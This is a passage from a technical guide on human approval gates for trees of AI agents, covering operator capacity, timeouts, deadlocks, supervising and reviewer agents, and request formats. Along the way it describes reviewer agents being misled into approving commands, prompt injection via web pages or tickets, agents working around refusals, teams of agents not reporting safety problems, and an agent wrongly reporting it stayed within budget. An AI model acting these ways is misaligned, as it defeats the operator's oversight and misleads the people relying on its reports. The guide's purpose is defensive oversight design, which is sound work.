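Batching changes when requests reach the operator, but too many agents will still produce more requests than one person can answer. Robotics researchers met this problem first. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put the robot back on course. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can handle:

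fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works for 20 minutes between requests and an answer takes one minute, the fan-out is 20 / 1 + 1 = 21 agents. This assumes that the operator turns to each agent the moment it stops. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time an agent waits before the operator begins to deal with it:

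fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a wait of three minutes, the same operator can handle only 20 / (1 + 3) + 1 = 6 agents.

In a test of the correction, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones through two 30-minute sessions. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36–67%, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

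Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Queues behind other drones accounted for much less. One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users focused on improving the schedule and neglected the drones. This suggests that an approval screen should show what needs an answer now and not invite the operator to rearrange the queue.

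A simple queueing model shows how waits grow with the number of agents. Engineers call it M/M/1: requests arrive at random, answer times vary at random around an average, and one person answers. If each of *N* agents asks every 20 minutes and an answer takes one minute on average, the operator's load is *N*/20, and

mean wait in minutes = load / (1 − load)

Going from 10 agents to 18 raises the load from 0.5 to 0.9 and the mean wait from 1 minute to 9 minutes. At 20 agents, the queue grows without limit.

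The model leaves out the fact that an agent waiting at a gate stops asking. A variant that engineers use for machines waiting for repair takes this into account. The last column below assumes that each agent works for 20 minutes after an answer before it asks again:

| Agents | Load in the simple model | Mean wait in the simple model | Mean wait if waiting agents stop asking |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
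| 10 | 50% | 1.0 minute | 0.6 minutes |
| 14 | 70% | 2.3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9.0 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | No limit | 2.8 minutes |

The queue in the last column stays short partly because the agents do less work. With 18 agents, each spends about 13% of its time waiting for the operator to start or finish answering.

Both versions are also optimistic in assuming that the operator never leaves the desk and loses no time switching tasks. They assume that requests arrive independently, but sub-agents that start together tend to reach their gates together. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed markedly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the simple model, an operator reaches that level with 14 agents, and one with other duties should have fewer.

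No general number exists for how many agents one operator can handle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) compares the problem to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise, which varies with the goal and the field. A builder can measure the operator's load instead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum review load for each person and risk level, and tracking how long requests have been waiting. If the load passes the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A system with a single operator can't add reviewers, so the harness needs a list of agents it can safely pause.

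### When nobody answers

A request can wait indefinitely unless the builder sets a limit. LangGraph keeps a paused run's state with no built-in expiry, according to tianpan.co's *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars*, which recommends time limits with escalation. With one operator, escalation can mean sending a reminder through a channel that is harder to miss, such as a phone call after an unread message, or passing the request to a deputy the operator named in advance.

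When the time limit passes without an answer, the harness has to treat silence as either a no or a yes. The most automated version of the drone software treated it as a yes, giving the operator 30 seconds to veto before a drone armed or fired. That rule is dangerous at an approval gate because it would carry out requests that nobody had noticed. The harness should treat silence as a no. An action harmless enough to run after 30 seconds without an answer probably did not need a gate.

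When an approval request expires, the harness should tell the agent that nobody answered, that the action did not run, and whether the agent may ask again later. This message should be distinct from an ordinary rejection, because the operator may have been asleep and made no decision.

The operator's time limit should start when the operator can see the request. Otherwise, time the request spends in a batching window or behind an unfinished dependency would count against the operator before they could answer. Any limit on how long a parent waits for its sub-agent also has to be longer than the operator's. If Data stopped waiting for Cleanup after ten minutes and started another, the operator could get a second request for the same deletion while the first was still open.

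*SemaClaw* extends an agent's session whenever the user does anything, so a slow approval does not end the session and lose its work. The approval request needs a separate time limit, because an operator who is chatting about something else keeps the session alive but may not have seen the request.

### Agents that wait in a circle

Approval requests can deadlock, with everyone waiting for someone else. In a case tianpan.co sketches, two agents need something from each other, and their requests go to different reviewers. Each reviewer needs a fact from the agent in the other's queue before deciding, so the work stops for 19 hours.

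Computer scientists call this a deadlock. It requires four conditions: only one party can use a resource at a time, each party keeps what it has while it waits, nobody can take it away, and the parties wait on each other in a circle. Such a circle can still form with one operator instead of two reviewers, because the rules for batching and pausing can create one by themselves.

Suppose the harness holds P2 back until the copy is complete, and also waits for every branch to finish or raise a request before it shows anything to the operator:

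P1 waits for the batch → the batch waits for Cleanup → Cleanup waits for the copy → the copy waits for P1

The operator's screen stays empty, with no sign of a problem. To avoid this, the batching rule should count an agent that is waiting for another agent as paused.

A second circular wait can arise if the whole database move is a single LangGraph run and P1 and P2 come up together. The operator approves P1, and Backup copies the records. The program that checks the copy runs in a later round, which LangGraph will not start while P2 is pending, but the operator will not approve P2 until the check is complete.

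The harness can find such circles by recording what each waiting agent, request and rule is waiting for. Whenever a new wait begins, the harness follows the record from one wait to the next, and if this leads back to the start, it has found a circle. The record should also include the operator's own conditions, because the harness has no other way to tell that the operator is holding P2 until the check is complete.

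The simplest way to break a circle is to withdraw one of the requests. But according to tianpan.co, most agent systems cannot withdraw a request, and an agent may already have made other changes before it paused. An approval gate makes withdrawal easier because the gated action has not run yet. In the second circle, the harness can withdraw P2, let the check finish, and then ask again. An operator who sees P2 too early could also withdraw it, which would serve as the missing "not yet" answer.

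## Using a supervising agent to merge requests into one decision

Batching puts several requests in front of the operator at once, but the operator still has to work out how they fit together. A supervising agent can do some of that work beforehand by removing duplicates, ordering the requests and explaining what each one is for. The lead agent is the natural choice because it has the plan, but in many frameworks it stops when its sub-agents stop.

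### The merging dilemma

Louis ran into this problem while building a LangGraph orchestrator that split a question among several workers. Two or more workers could report the same missing evidence. Louis wanted to merge these reports, possibly with a language model, ask a person once, and then let all the workers continue.

Both of the obvious designs failed:

- If each worker pauses by itself, LangGraph saves its place but stops the run. The orchestrator belongs to that run, so it can't merge anything.
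- If each worker returns its question to the orchestrator as a result, the orchestrator can merge the questions and pause once. But LangGraph then counts the workers as finished, and they lose their place.

Louis first worked around this by having each worker return a copy of its state along with its question. After the person answered, the orchestrator restarted each worker with its saved state and the answer. This worked, but it duplicated what LangGraph's checkpoints do and filled the orchestrator with copies of every worker's state. Each worker also needed extra code to tell a fresh start from a continuation.

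Another forum user, pawel-twardziak, suggested keeping LangGraph's own pauses and answering them all in one call. In the sample script, three workers each write a draft in one step and pause for review in the next. LangGraph has saved the drafts by then, so resuming does not call the model again. The application receives three pauses and sends back three answers, each under its own request ID. The application does any merging before it sends the answers.

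Louis objected that the merging might need a language model, and that no step of the graph can run while the graph is paused. Louis finally chose a separate service beside the main program. It collects the pauses, merges them, gets the person's reply and builds the list of answers for LangGraph. The workers keep their checkpoints and take no part in the merging.

An agent tree can use the same arrangement. When parent agents wait for their sub-agents, the harness can call a model outside the paused run to act as the supervising agent, and give it the plan, the task messages and the pending requests. If the sub-agents run in the background, as they usually do in Claude Code, the lead agent is still active and could merge the requests itself.

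### From several requests to one message

The merging takes seven steps:

1. Collect each request as the harness recorded it, with its request ID, origin path, tool and arguments.
2. Remove duplicates, but keep every request ID that the remaining item stands for.
3. Group requests that serve the same purpose or use the same resource, such as a database or a budget.
4. Order each group by dependency, and hold back any request whose earlier steps are incomplete.
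5. Flag conflicts, such as two requests that together break a limit.
6. Ask the operator once, in a message that takes a separate answer for each item.
7. Turn the reply into one decision per request ID. A request that the reply does not settle stays pending.

Ordinary code can collect requests and, if someone has listed the dependencies, put the requests in order. A language model helps mainly when two requests describe the same thing in different words.

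Matching requests may need one shared answer or separate answers. If Backup and Billing both ask which time zone the customer records use, the harness can send one reply to both. If two sub-agents each request the same $12,400 refund for the same customer, sending one approval to both would pay the customer twice. The supervising agent should show the operator both requests and mark them as a possible duplicate. If the company owes only one refund, the operator approves one request and the harness withdraws the other.

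A code sample from Microsoft contains an apparently unintended example of a conflict. In Microsoft's *Concurrent Workflow with Tool Approval Requests*, two agents manage one portfolio, one of them trading Microsoft shares and the other Google shares. Both receive the same instruction, which allows them to use at most $5,000. In the sample output, they ask to make these purchases at the sample's invented prices:

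- 13 Microsoft shares × $378.90 = $4,925.70
- 35 Google shares × $140.25 = $4,908.75

Each purchase is within the limit, but together they cost $9,834.45. The sample approves both automatically, and the Microsoft agent then reports that it stayed within the limit. An operator who answered the requests one at a time could easily make the same mistake. A merging step that grouped the two purchases under one budget would reveal the problem by adding their prices.

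### The database move, merged

Suppose all four requests in the database move are waiting, and Billing is still correcting addresses in the old database.

| Step | Result |
| :- | :- |
| Collect | P1, P2, P3 and P4 |
| Remove duplicates | None, because the four actions differ |
| Group | P1, P2 and P3 belong to the move, and P4 is a separate refund |
| Order | P1, then P2, then P3; P4 can come at any time |
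| Flag conflicts | P2 would delete a database that Billing is still changing |
| Ask once | The operator can answer P1 and P4 now; P2 and P3 appear as later steps that are not yet open for approval |

The operator replies, "Copy the records. Leave the refund until I've checked the amount." The harness records an approval for P1 and keeps P4 pending. A reply of "yes to everything" would approve P1 and P4, but not P2 or P3, because the message did not offer them for approval.

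P2 becomes ready when Billing has stopped changing the old database and a program has confirmed that the copy includes the corrected addresses. P3 follows the deletion. The operator therefore gets at least three messages, the same number as with careful batching, but merging lets the operator see what P1 leads to before approving it. An operator who does not want to lose the old database can say so before the copying starts.

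A simple count protects against lost requests. Each request ID that the harness collects must end up in exactly one group:

collected = shown + held back + withdrawn + settled by the supervising agent

For the first message, that is 4 = 2 + 2 + 0 + 0. If the supervising agent left P4 out, the two sides would not match, and the harness itself could add P4 to the message.

### What the supervising agent may decide alone

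A supervising agent can make some decisions without the operator, as long as none of them lets a gated action run.

| Decision | Example | Safeguard |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Answer a factual question | Backup asks which storage region to use, and the plan names one | Quote the plan, and ask the operator if the plan gives no answer |
| Refuse a request | Cleanup asks to delete a database that is not part of the move | Log the refusal and its reason for the operator |
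| Send a request back for revision | The email from Notices gives the wrong date | Give the revised request a new ID |

These decisions can still do harm. If the supervising agent misreads the plan and gives Backup the wrong region, P1 will contain that error when it reaches the operator, who may not notice. A mistaken refusal can delay the whole move. The next message to the operator should therefore list what the supervising agent has decided since the previous message.

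A supervising agent also needs rules for what happens after it refuses a request. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a mode in which a separate reviewer agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, each refusal includes a reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. The main agent may continue only in a materially safer way. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn, so the two agents can't repeat the same dispute indefinitely.

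The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer sees the user's decision when it reviews the retry, and it can refuse again if its policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. An approval system for a tree of agents should let the operator overrule the supervising agent unless a fixed rule forbids the action.

The open project hyperhive uses managers to filter requests. According to its *Approvals + helper events* (2026), each manager decides which configuration changes for its own sub-agents to submit, and a sub-manager does the same for its part of the tree. No change takes effect until the operator clicks to approve it.

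### Whether it should also approve

Approving is riskier than refusing because a mistaken approval lets the action run. Using a supervising agent is still worth considering, since the human testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with a reviewer agent than with manual approval. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. After those refusals, the agent finds a safer way in four cases and asks the user in three.

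In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task. It stopped 99.3% of attacks that used hostile instructions to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

These results support using a separate reviewer, not letting the lead agent approve requests from its own tree. Trębacz and colleagues explain that developers optimize the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. In the database move, the lead agent can't finish until P2 goes ahead, so approving P2 is its fastest way to complete the task. A reviewer whose only task is the review has less of this pressure, and a developer can test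 it separately. This arrangement can also cover a tree of agents, as in a change to Codex by charley-oai (2026) that sends sub-agents' approval requests to the reviewer too.

Even a separate reviewer may lack the information it needs. The Codex reviewer gets a shortened transcript and the exact request. It can run read-only checks but rarely does. A transcript that covers only Cleanup's work won't show whether Backup's copy is complete. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company warns that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

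A builder can therefore use a separate reviewer for the actions that the rules assign to an automatic check. A reviewer that misses about one overreaching action in ten is acceptable when the damage is small and reversible, but not when a company could lose its only customer database. P1 to P4 should still need the operator's own answer, and the lead agent should not approve any action that a rule has gated.

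### Who can ask and who can answer

Pitboss is a program that runs trees of Claude agents. Its *Depth-2 sub-leads* states that "the root lead is not an approval authority" and that requests from every layer go to the operator. By default, the root lead can't read data stored by a sub-lead's part of the tree. This keeps the contexts separate, but it would prevent the root lead from checking a sub-lead's request against the work behind it. A builder who wanted the root lead to explain requests would have to allow that access when the sub-lead starts.

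Pitboss also lets only leads and sub-leads request approval, not the workers below them, according to its *Approval tools*. A lead can include its reason, the files and services involved, the known risks and a way to undo the action. The operator probably gets fewer and better-explained requests. However, a worker that discovers a risk halfway through its job can't pause and ask. Its lead has to foresee the risk or wait for the worker to finish, which brings back half of Louis's dilemma.

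In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a parent workflow can answer a request instead of the operator. Developers can nest workflows to any depth. According to Microsoft's *Sub-Workflows*, the Python version normally sends an inner workflow's request to connected parts of the parent workflow, which can answer it. The developer has to change the `propagate_request` setting to pass the request to the outside application, and so to a person. The C# version passes requests to the application without such a setting. A developer who copied an approval design from C# to Python could therefore mistakenly leave the decision to a component of the parent workflow.

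The Python version also resumes an inner workflow only when all its pending requests have answers. If Data were an inner workflow with P1 and P2 both pending, and the operator approved P1, the copy would not start until P2 also had an answer. Merging the two requests into one message would not fix this. The harness has to stop Cleanup from raising P2 until the copy is complete.

In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate that starts in plan mode can read but not change anything until it has a plan, which it sends to the lead session for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code approves every such plan automatically, without review by the lead. The usual permission prompts still apply when the teammate later edits files or runs commands. In the database move, Cleanup's plan could therefore be "approved" without any person or agent having read it, and the only real check would be the one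 before the deletion.

### Two approval brokers

The permission system in *SemaClaw*, PermissionBridge, passes requests to the user without merging them. It handles approvals and agents' questions, and the user can answer in the messaging app Telegram or on a web page. Tools that act only inside the system run without approval, while tools that reach outside it need approval for each call by default.

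SemaClaw has a separate scheduler with information that a merging step could use. A lead agent lists tasks and their dependencies, and the scheduler rejects the list if any dependencies are circular. The scheduler then starts each task once the tasks it depends on have ended. Failed and timed-out tasks count as ended, so one failure does not block everything after it.

That rule would be dangerous in the database move because the scheduler would start Cleanup even if Backup failed. Cleanup would receive the result of Backup's task, and the deletion would still need approval, but the operator might see P2 and assume that the copy had succeeded. The dependency between P1 and P2 should therefore require a successful, checked copy. Claude Code's agent teams allow a similar check through a hook that runs when a teammate marks a task as complete. If the check fails, the task stays open, and no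 teammate can claim the tasks that depend on it.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a broker service that several applications can share. An agent sends the service a request with the proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for deciding it. The service either applies the criteria itself or finds a suitable person to decide. The agent can give the service an address to send the result to, or check back for it, which works even on a machine that accepts no incoming connections. The result records whether a person or the system decided.

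The possible outcomes include "defer", which would let the operator answer "not yet", an option most systems lack. Cheng and Cheng describe an architecture but do not test it, so we don't know how well operators would use this option.

Their design is weak when the agent making the request also supplies the decision criteria, and Pitboss has a milder form of this weakness. Its rules run as ordinary code before a request reaches the operator, and the first matching rule can approve the request, refuse it or require human review. Pitboss' *Approvals* gives an example rule that stops any cost above $0.50. The lead supplies the cost estimate in its own request, so a lead that underestimates the cost can unintentionally bypass the rule. A broker should take the tool, the arguments and the amount from the held tool call, and keep the decision criteria where no agent can change them.

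Developers also need to choose carefully whether Pitboss holds, approves or refuses requests when the operator's screen is not connected. The same setting applies to requests that expire. If a developer chooses automatic approval for an unattended run, Pitboss approves requests that no one has answered. Version 0.7.0 added a warning for runs that have approval gates but no screen on which to answer them.

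### Agent, broker or shared inbox

A shared inbox is simpler than a broker with rules or a supervising agent. It lists the waiting requests and leaves the rest to the operator. Claude Code's agent view works this way for background sessions. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, it groups the sessions that need input, and a small model writes a one-line summary of each. The preview of a waiting session shows the exact question and how long the session has been waiting.

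Agent view does not list sub-agents or teammates separately, so the whole database move would appear as one row. It suits three unrelated jobs better than four related requests from one tree.

| Design | What the operator gets | Where it fits | Main weakness |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shared inbox | Separate requests in one list | Independent jobs | The operator has to find the order and the conflicts |
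| Approval broker with rules | The original requests, grouped and held back by fixed rules | A tree whose dependencies the plan lists | It can't explain a request or find a link that nobody listed |
| Supervising agent | One message that explains how the requests fit together | Related requests from several branches | It can leave out or misdescribe a request |

A supervising agent can omit a request, describe one misleadingly, delay an urgent one, or fail, leaving the operator with no requests at all. Most of these risks shrink if the broker delivers the original requests to the operator and the supervising agent only adds explanations.

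In this combined design, the broker stores each request and shows its tool and arguments exactly as the harness recorded them. The supervising agent gets a read-only copy and returns a short explanation for each request ID. It can suggest how to group requests and point out possible conflicts, but it can't change or approve a request. If the agent refuses a request or sends one back, the broker records this and shows it to the operator.

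The broker can then catch an omission by comparing the request IDs. It can also limit the delay by showing the requests without explanations if the supervising agent has not finished within, say, 20 seconds. This timeout also handles the case where the supervising agent fails completely. The broker remains a single point of failure, but it is an ordinary program that keeps its queue in a database, so it can restart and continue where it stopped.

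Misleading explanations are harder to prevent. Suppose the broker shows the exact command to delete the customer database, and the supervising agent writes above it, "Remove storage that is no longer in use." A tired operator may read only the explanation. The builder can reduce this risk by having code supply the facts the decision depends on, such as whether the copy matches and which agents have changed the old database since. The request's wording and layout also matter.

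The supervising agent also reads text from every branch. If Notices picks up hostile instructions from a web page and repeats them in its request, they could affect how the supervising agent describes P2. Claude Code's auto mode automatically checks messages between agents before delivery and can block them, which would help here. A builder can also have the supervising agent explain unrelated requests in separate model calls, so that text from one can't influence the explanation of another.

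A broker with rules is probably enough for a tree with a few well-known dependencies. A supervising agent is worth adding when requests often depend on work in other branches and the operator keeps asking why an action is needed. The builder can add one later without rebuilding the system, because the broker works without it.

### One agent responsible for the whole result

A supervising agent is less useful when a sub-agent finds a problem and does not report it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this happens in teams of agents that each behave well alone. They call it diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that a bystander is less likely to help when others are present.

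In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of finding at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge $500. Treating only the 27 patients needed to meet the safety goal and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

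The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases found by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share found by a single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked. Having the manager review each part did not reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager. The most reliable change was having the manager write a safety document for the whole system and name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file.

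A second task, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, gave weaker results. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across five Claude models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
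| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

A safety lead alone did as well as a single agent on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the news task. On the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage falls from 24.1 points to 3.9 after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, the same adjustment reduces the advantage only from 12.4 points to 10.4. These behaviors were not randomly assigned, so even the sepsis result does not prove that they caused the difference.

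The study bears on approval systems only indirectly. It used only Claude models, with no human operator or approval gates, and it measured the quality of what the agents built, not whether they asked before acting. Its safety lead could test and repair the program, which is different from having the power to approve a deletion.

The study does give builders a reason not to rely on sub-agents to report every problem upward. Cleanup might find that Billing changed the old database after the copy, treat this as Data's concern, and request the deletion anyway. A supervising agent that only waits for reports is similar to the study's project manager, and reporting to that manager did not reliably help.

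The builder can instead give one agent read access to both databases and the draft email, and have it check the whole move. The study offers some support for keeping this agent separate from the lead agent. In a third set of tasks, on writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

In the database move, before P2 goes to the operator, the checking agent would look for changes made after the copy. If it found the 40 corrected addresses missing from the new database, it could send P2 back and have Backup copy those records again within the limits the operator approved in P1. The operator would then receive P2 with the result of the new check.

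## Writing the request and making the answer match what runs

Even a well-timed request can lead the operator to a bad decision if it leaves out an important fact. A good decision can also go wrong if the action or the data changes after the decision but before the harness runs the action.

### What each item needs

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a review request describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. In an agent tree, the operator also needs to know how the request affects the others, so each item should have seven parts:

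| Part | What it tells the operator | Where it comes from |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Exact action and arguments | What will run | The held tool call |
| Origin path | Which agent asked, and which agents it works for | The harness's record of the tree |
| Reason | Why the agent wants the action | The agent, in words marked as its own |
| Dependent requests | What else the answer affects | The dependencies in the plan |
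| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the action | The rule that created the gate |
| Effect of a refusal | What happens after a no | The dependencies in the plan |
| Expiry | How long the operator has, and what silence means | The time limit |

The agent asking for approval has to supply only the reason. Ordinary code can fill in the rest of the request, so a mistake in the agent's reason can't spread to the other parts.

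The screen must show an action's exact arguments beside any summary an agent writes. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, points out that the explanation comes from the same model whose action the operator is checking. If hostile text in a support ticket has misled the model, it can give a convincing explanation for a wrong action.

An accurate summary can also hide a problem. Notices could describe P3 as "Tell customers that their old data is gone" whether the recipient list is `current_customers`, with 8,200 addresses, or `all_contacts`, which might include thousands of people who left years ago. The operator can tell which list it is only from the arguments.

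Raw arguments can be hard to read, though, and few people would notice an extra zero in `amount_cents=1240000`. Holloran recommends adding a line that code computes from the arguments and the company's records, such as "Refund $940.00 of $94.00". An operator would spot that mistake at once, but would miss it if the request said only "I'm processing the customer's refund".

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a standard form for the lines of detail in an approval request. A request to send a message can show the destination, the number of recipients and whether the recipients are outside the company. A payment request can show the exact amount, the currency and the payee. The component that raises the request supplies these facts, and the chat apps that display them never infer them from the text. On a Mac, OpenClaw also shows the full command with any invisible characters made visible,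 and pressing Return alone does not approve it.

### The full request for the database move

Here is the merged message in full, with invented names and times. As before, the operator can answer only P1 and P4 now.

```
DATABASE MOVE: 2 items to answer now, 2 later steps

P1  ANSWER NOW
Action         copy_records(source="customers_old",
               target="newstore_eu",
               tables=["profiles", "addresses", "orders"],
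               include_changes_until="P2")
Origin         Lead agent > Data > Backup
Effect         Sends the records of 8,200 customers to another company
Agent's words  "The plan moves all customer data to the new provider."
Affects        P2 and P3
Undo           The company can delete the copy but can't take back
               the disclosure
If you refuse  No records leave the company. P2 and P3 will not run.
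               P4 can still run.
Expires        17:00 today. No answer means no copy.
Answer         [Approve]  [Edit]  [Refuse]  [Not yet]

P4  ANSWER NOW
Action         refund(customer=3127, invoice=5521, amount_cents=1240000)
Origin         Lead agent > Billing
Effect         Refunds $12,400.00 of the $12,400.00 paid
Agent's words  "The customer paid this invoice twice."
Affects        No other request
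Undo           Only if the customer pays the money back
If you refuse  The customer gets no refund. The move continues.
Expires        17:00 today. No answer means no refund.
Answer         [Approve]  [Edit]  [Refuse]  [Not yet]

P2  LATER: opens when the copy is complete and matches the original
Action         delete_database(name="customers_old")
Origin         Lead agent > Data > Cleanup
Effect         Deletes the original records of 8,200 customers
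Agent's words  "The company does not need this database after the move."
Affects        P3
Undo           Only from a working copy
If you refuse  The company keeps both databases. P3 will not run.
Expires        3 hours after it opens. If you don't answer, the database is not deleted.

P3  LATER: opens when the deletion is complete
Action         send_email(to="current_customers",
               body="We have moved your data and deleted the old copy.")
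Origin         Lead agent > Notices
Effect         Sends 8,200 emails outside the company
Agent's words  "Customers should know that the old copy is gone."
Affects        No other request
Undo           Nobody can recall the emails
If you refuse  Customers get no notice. The deletion stands.
Expires        3 hours after it opens. No answer means no email.
```

Because this is a lot to read, the screen could fold P2 and P3 to their first two lines, but it should always show the action and effect of anything the operator can approve now. How much detail works best is an open question. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that approval records can't answer it, because they contain what reviewers saw and decided but not what they would have decided from a different screen.

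### Answering item by item

Each answer applies to one request ID. After a refusal, the harness follows the dependencies and withdraws every request that needed the refused action:

| The operator's answers | P1 | P2 and P3 | P4 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Approve P1 and P4 | Runs | Open later, one at a time | Runs |
| Refuse P1, approve P4 | Does not run | Withdrawn | Runs |
| Approve P1, refuse P4 | Runs | Open later, one at a time | Does not run |
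| "Not yet" to P1, approve P4 | Stays pending | Stay closed | Runs |

Builders have few examples of this kind of request to copy. In the deployed systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed, most of those with approval gates ask about one command or call at a time.

A mixed answer gives the harness two duties, which Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, define separately. It must prevent every refused action and complete every approved action that is still possible and whose conditions still hold. The second duty needs a running list:

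unfinished work = actions approved in the latest decision − actions completed

If the operator refuses P1 and approves P4, the list contains P4 until the refund goes through. A system that refused everything would be useless by the second measure, even though it would be perfectly safe by the first.

### When the action doesn't follow the answer

Deng and colleagues tested both duties in several places. They first gave three language models 100 customer-service cases each, and ran every case once with an approval and once with a refusal. They judged the results by changes in the shop's records, not by the model's report.

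No model carried out a refused action in any of the 300 refusal runs. In the approval runs, GPT-6.1-Sol finished 96 of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 finished 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished all 100. In one of the seven unfinished cases, the model carried out one of two approved actions and then asked again about the other. Some of the seven were reasonable, as when a model found a price difference and left it for the customer to confirm.

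In a follow-up on 30 tasks, the model received a running list in some runs of what the person had approved and what was already done. With this list, all three models completed 150 of 150 runs, compared with 142 of 150 for GPT-6.1-Sol without it. The differences could be due to chance, but keeping such a list takes little effort.

The software around the models lost more approvals than the models did. Deng and colleagues tested version 2.14.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) on three tasks in which two parallel agents each proposed canceling an order, and approved both cancellations. Both cancellations ran when the approvals went back separately, but only one ran when they went back in a combined reply. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models. The fault could cause a consolidated request to fail, so the broker should return each answer separately and check that each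 approved action has run. The same study found no lost approvals in its valid replays through OpenAI's kit and LangGraph.

CrewAI 1.15.37, another agent framework, recorded approvals but did not run 336 of 672 approved actions. All the missed actions were at points where parallel branches joined or the program chose between routes. CrewAI blocked the action in all 672 runs where approval was refused. After a repair to its scheduling code, it ran all 672 approved actions. The runs reuse 42 proposals, so they locate the fault but don't measure how often users would encounter it.

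The opposite failure appeared in n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. Of 59 public workflows that Deng and colleagues could compare, four carried out the action after a refusal. Three sent a customer response, queued a video or published a social media post without checking the answer. The fourth followed its refusal branch, which wrote the status "Approved". All four had an approval step, so a builder has to check what happens after a refusal as well as whether the step exists.

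### Passing refusals and edits to sub-agents

A bare "no" invites a sub-agent to try again with slightly different arguments. Holloran recommends giving the model a short reason, such as "amount exceeds order total", so that it can correct the request or explain the refusal. In a tree, the harness should also state how far the refusal reaches and whether the agent may ask again. If the operator refuses P1, two sub-agents need different messages:

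| Part of the message | To Backup, about P1 | To Cleanup, about P2 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Decision | The operator refused | The harness withdrew the request; the operator did not judge it |
| Reason | "We have no signed contract with the provider yet" | P2 needs the copy in P1 |
| Reach | Any transfer of customer records to this provider | Any action that destroys the old database |
| Asking again | Only after the operator reopens the move | Only after an approved and checked copy |
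| What to do now | Stop, and report that no records have left | Stop, and report that the old database is still in use |

The reach matters because Backup could otherwise export the records to a file and upload that instead. The harness should also store the refusal, because a new sub-agent may start without memory of it. The harness can then refuse an identical request automatically and add a note to a similar one, such as "You refused a related request at 14:10."

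A builder should check that agents receive refusals. In OpenClaw, an agent normally waits for the decision and receives a refusal as the tool's result. But for commands that run separately from the agent's turn, OpenClaw does not post refusals back to a sub-agent's session. The builder has to tell the sub-agent about the refusal some other way, or it may keep waiting for a result.

Edits need as much care as refusals, because they can change the effect of a later request. Suppose the operator removes `orders` from the tables in P1. Backup then copies only profiles and addresses, and the original P2 would delete the only record of every customer's orders. After an edit, the harness has to recheck every dependent request against the new arguments.

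A program can also apply an edit in a way the operator doesn't expect. ai-tool-guard, a library that adds approval checks to tools, merges the edited arguments into the original ones. If an operator tries to remove an optional `cc` field by leaving it out of the edit, the merge keeps the original value and the extra person still gets the email. The screen should therefore show the complete merged call before the operator confirms it.

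The agent that asked needs the edited arguments as well, since it may otherwise plan its next step around the original ones. The agent tool mast, which runs on ADK, keeps a separate record of every edit because ADK's log shows the model's proposed arguments next to the result of the operator's version, so a reader could easily misread what ran.

### When one answer should cover everything

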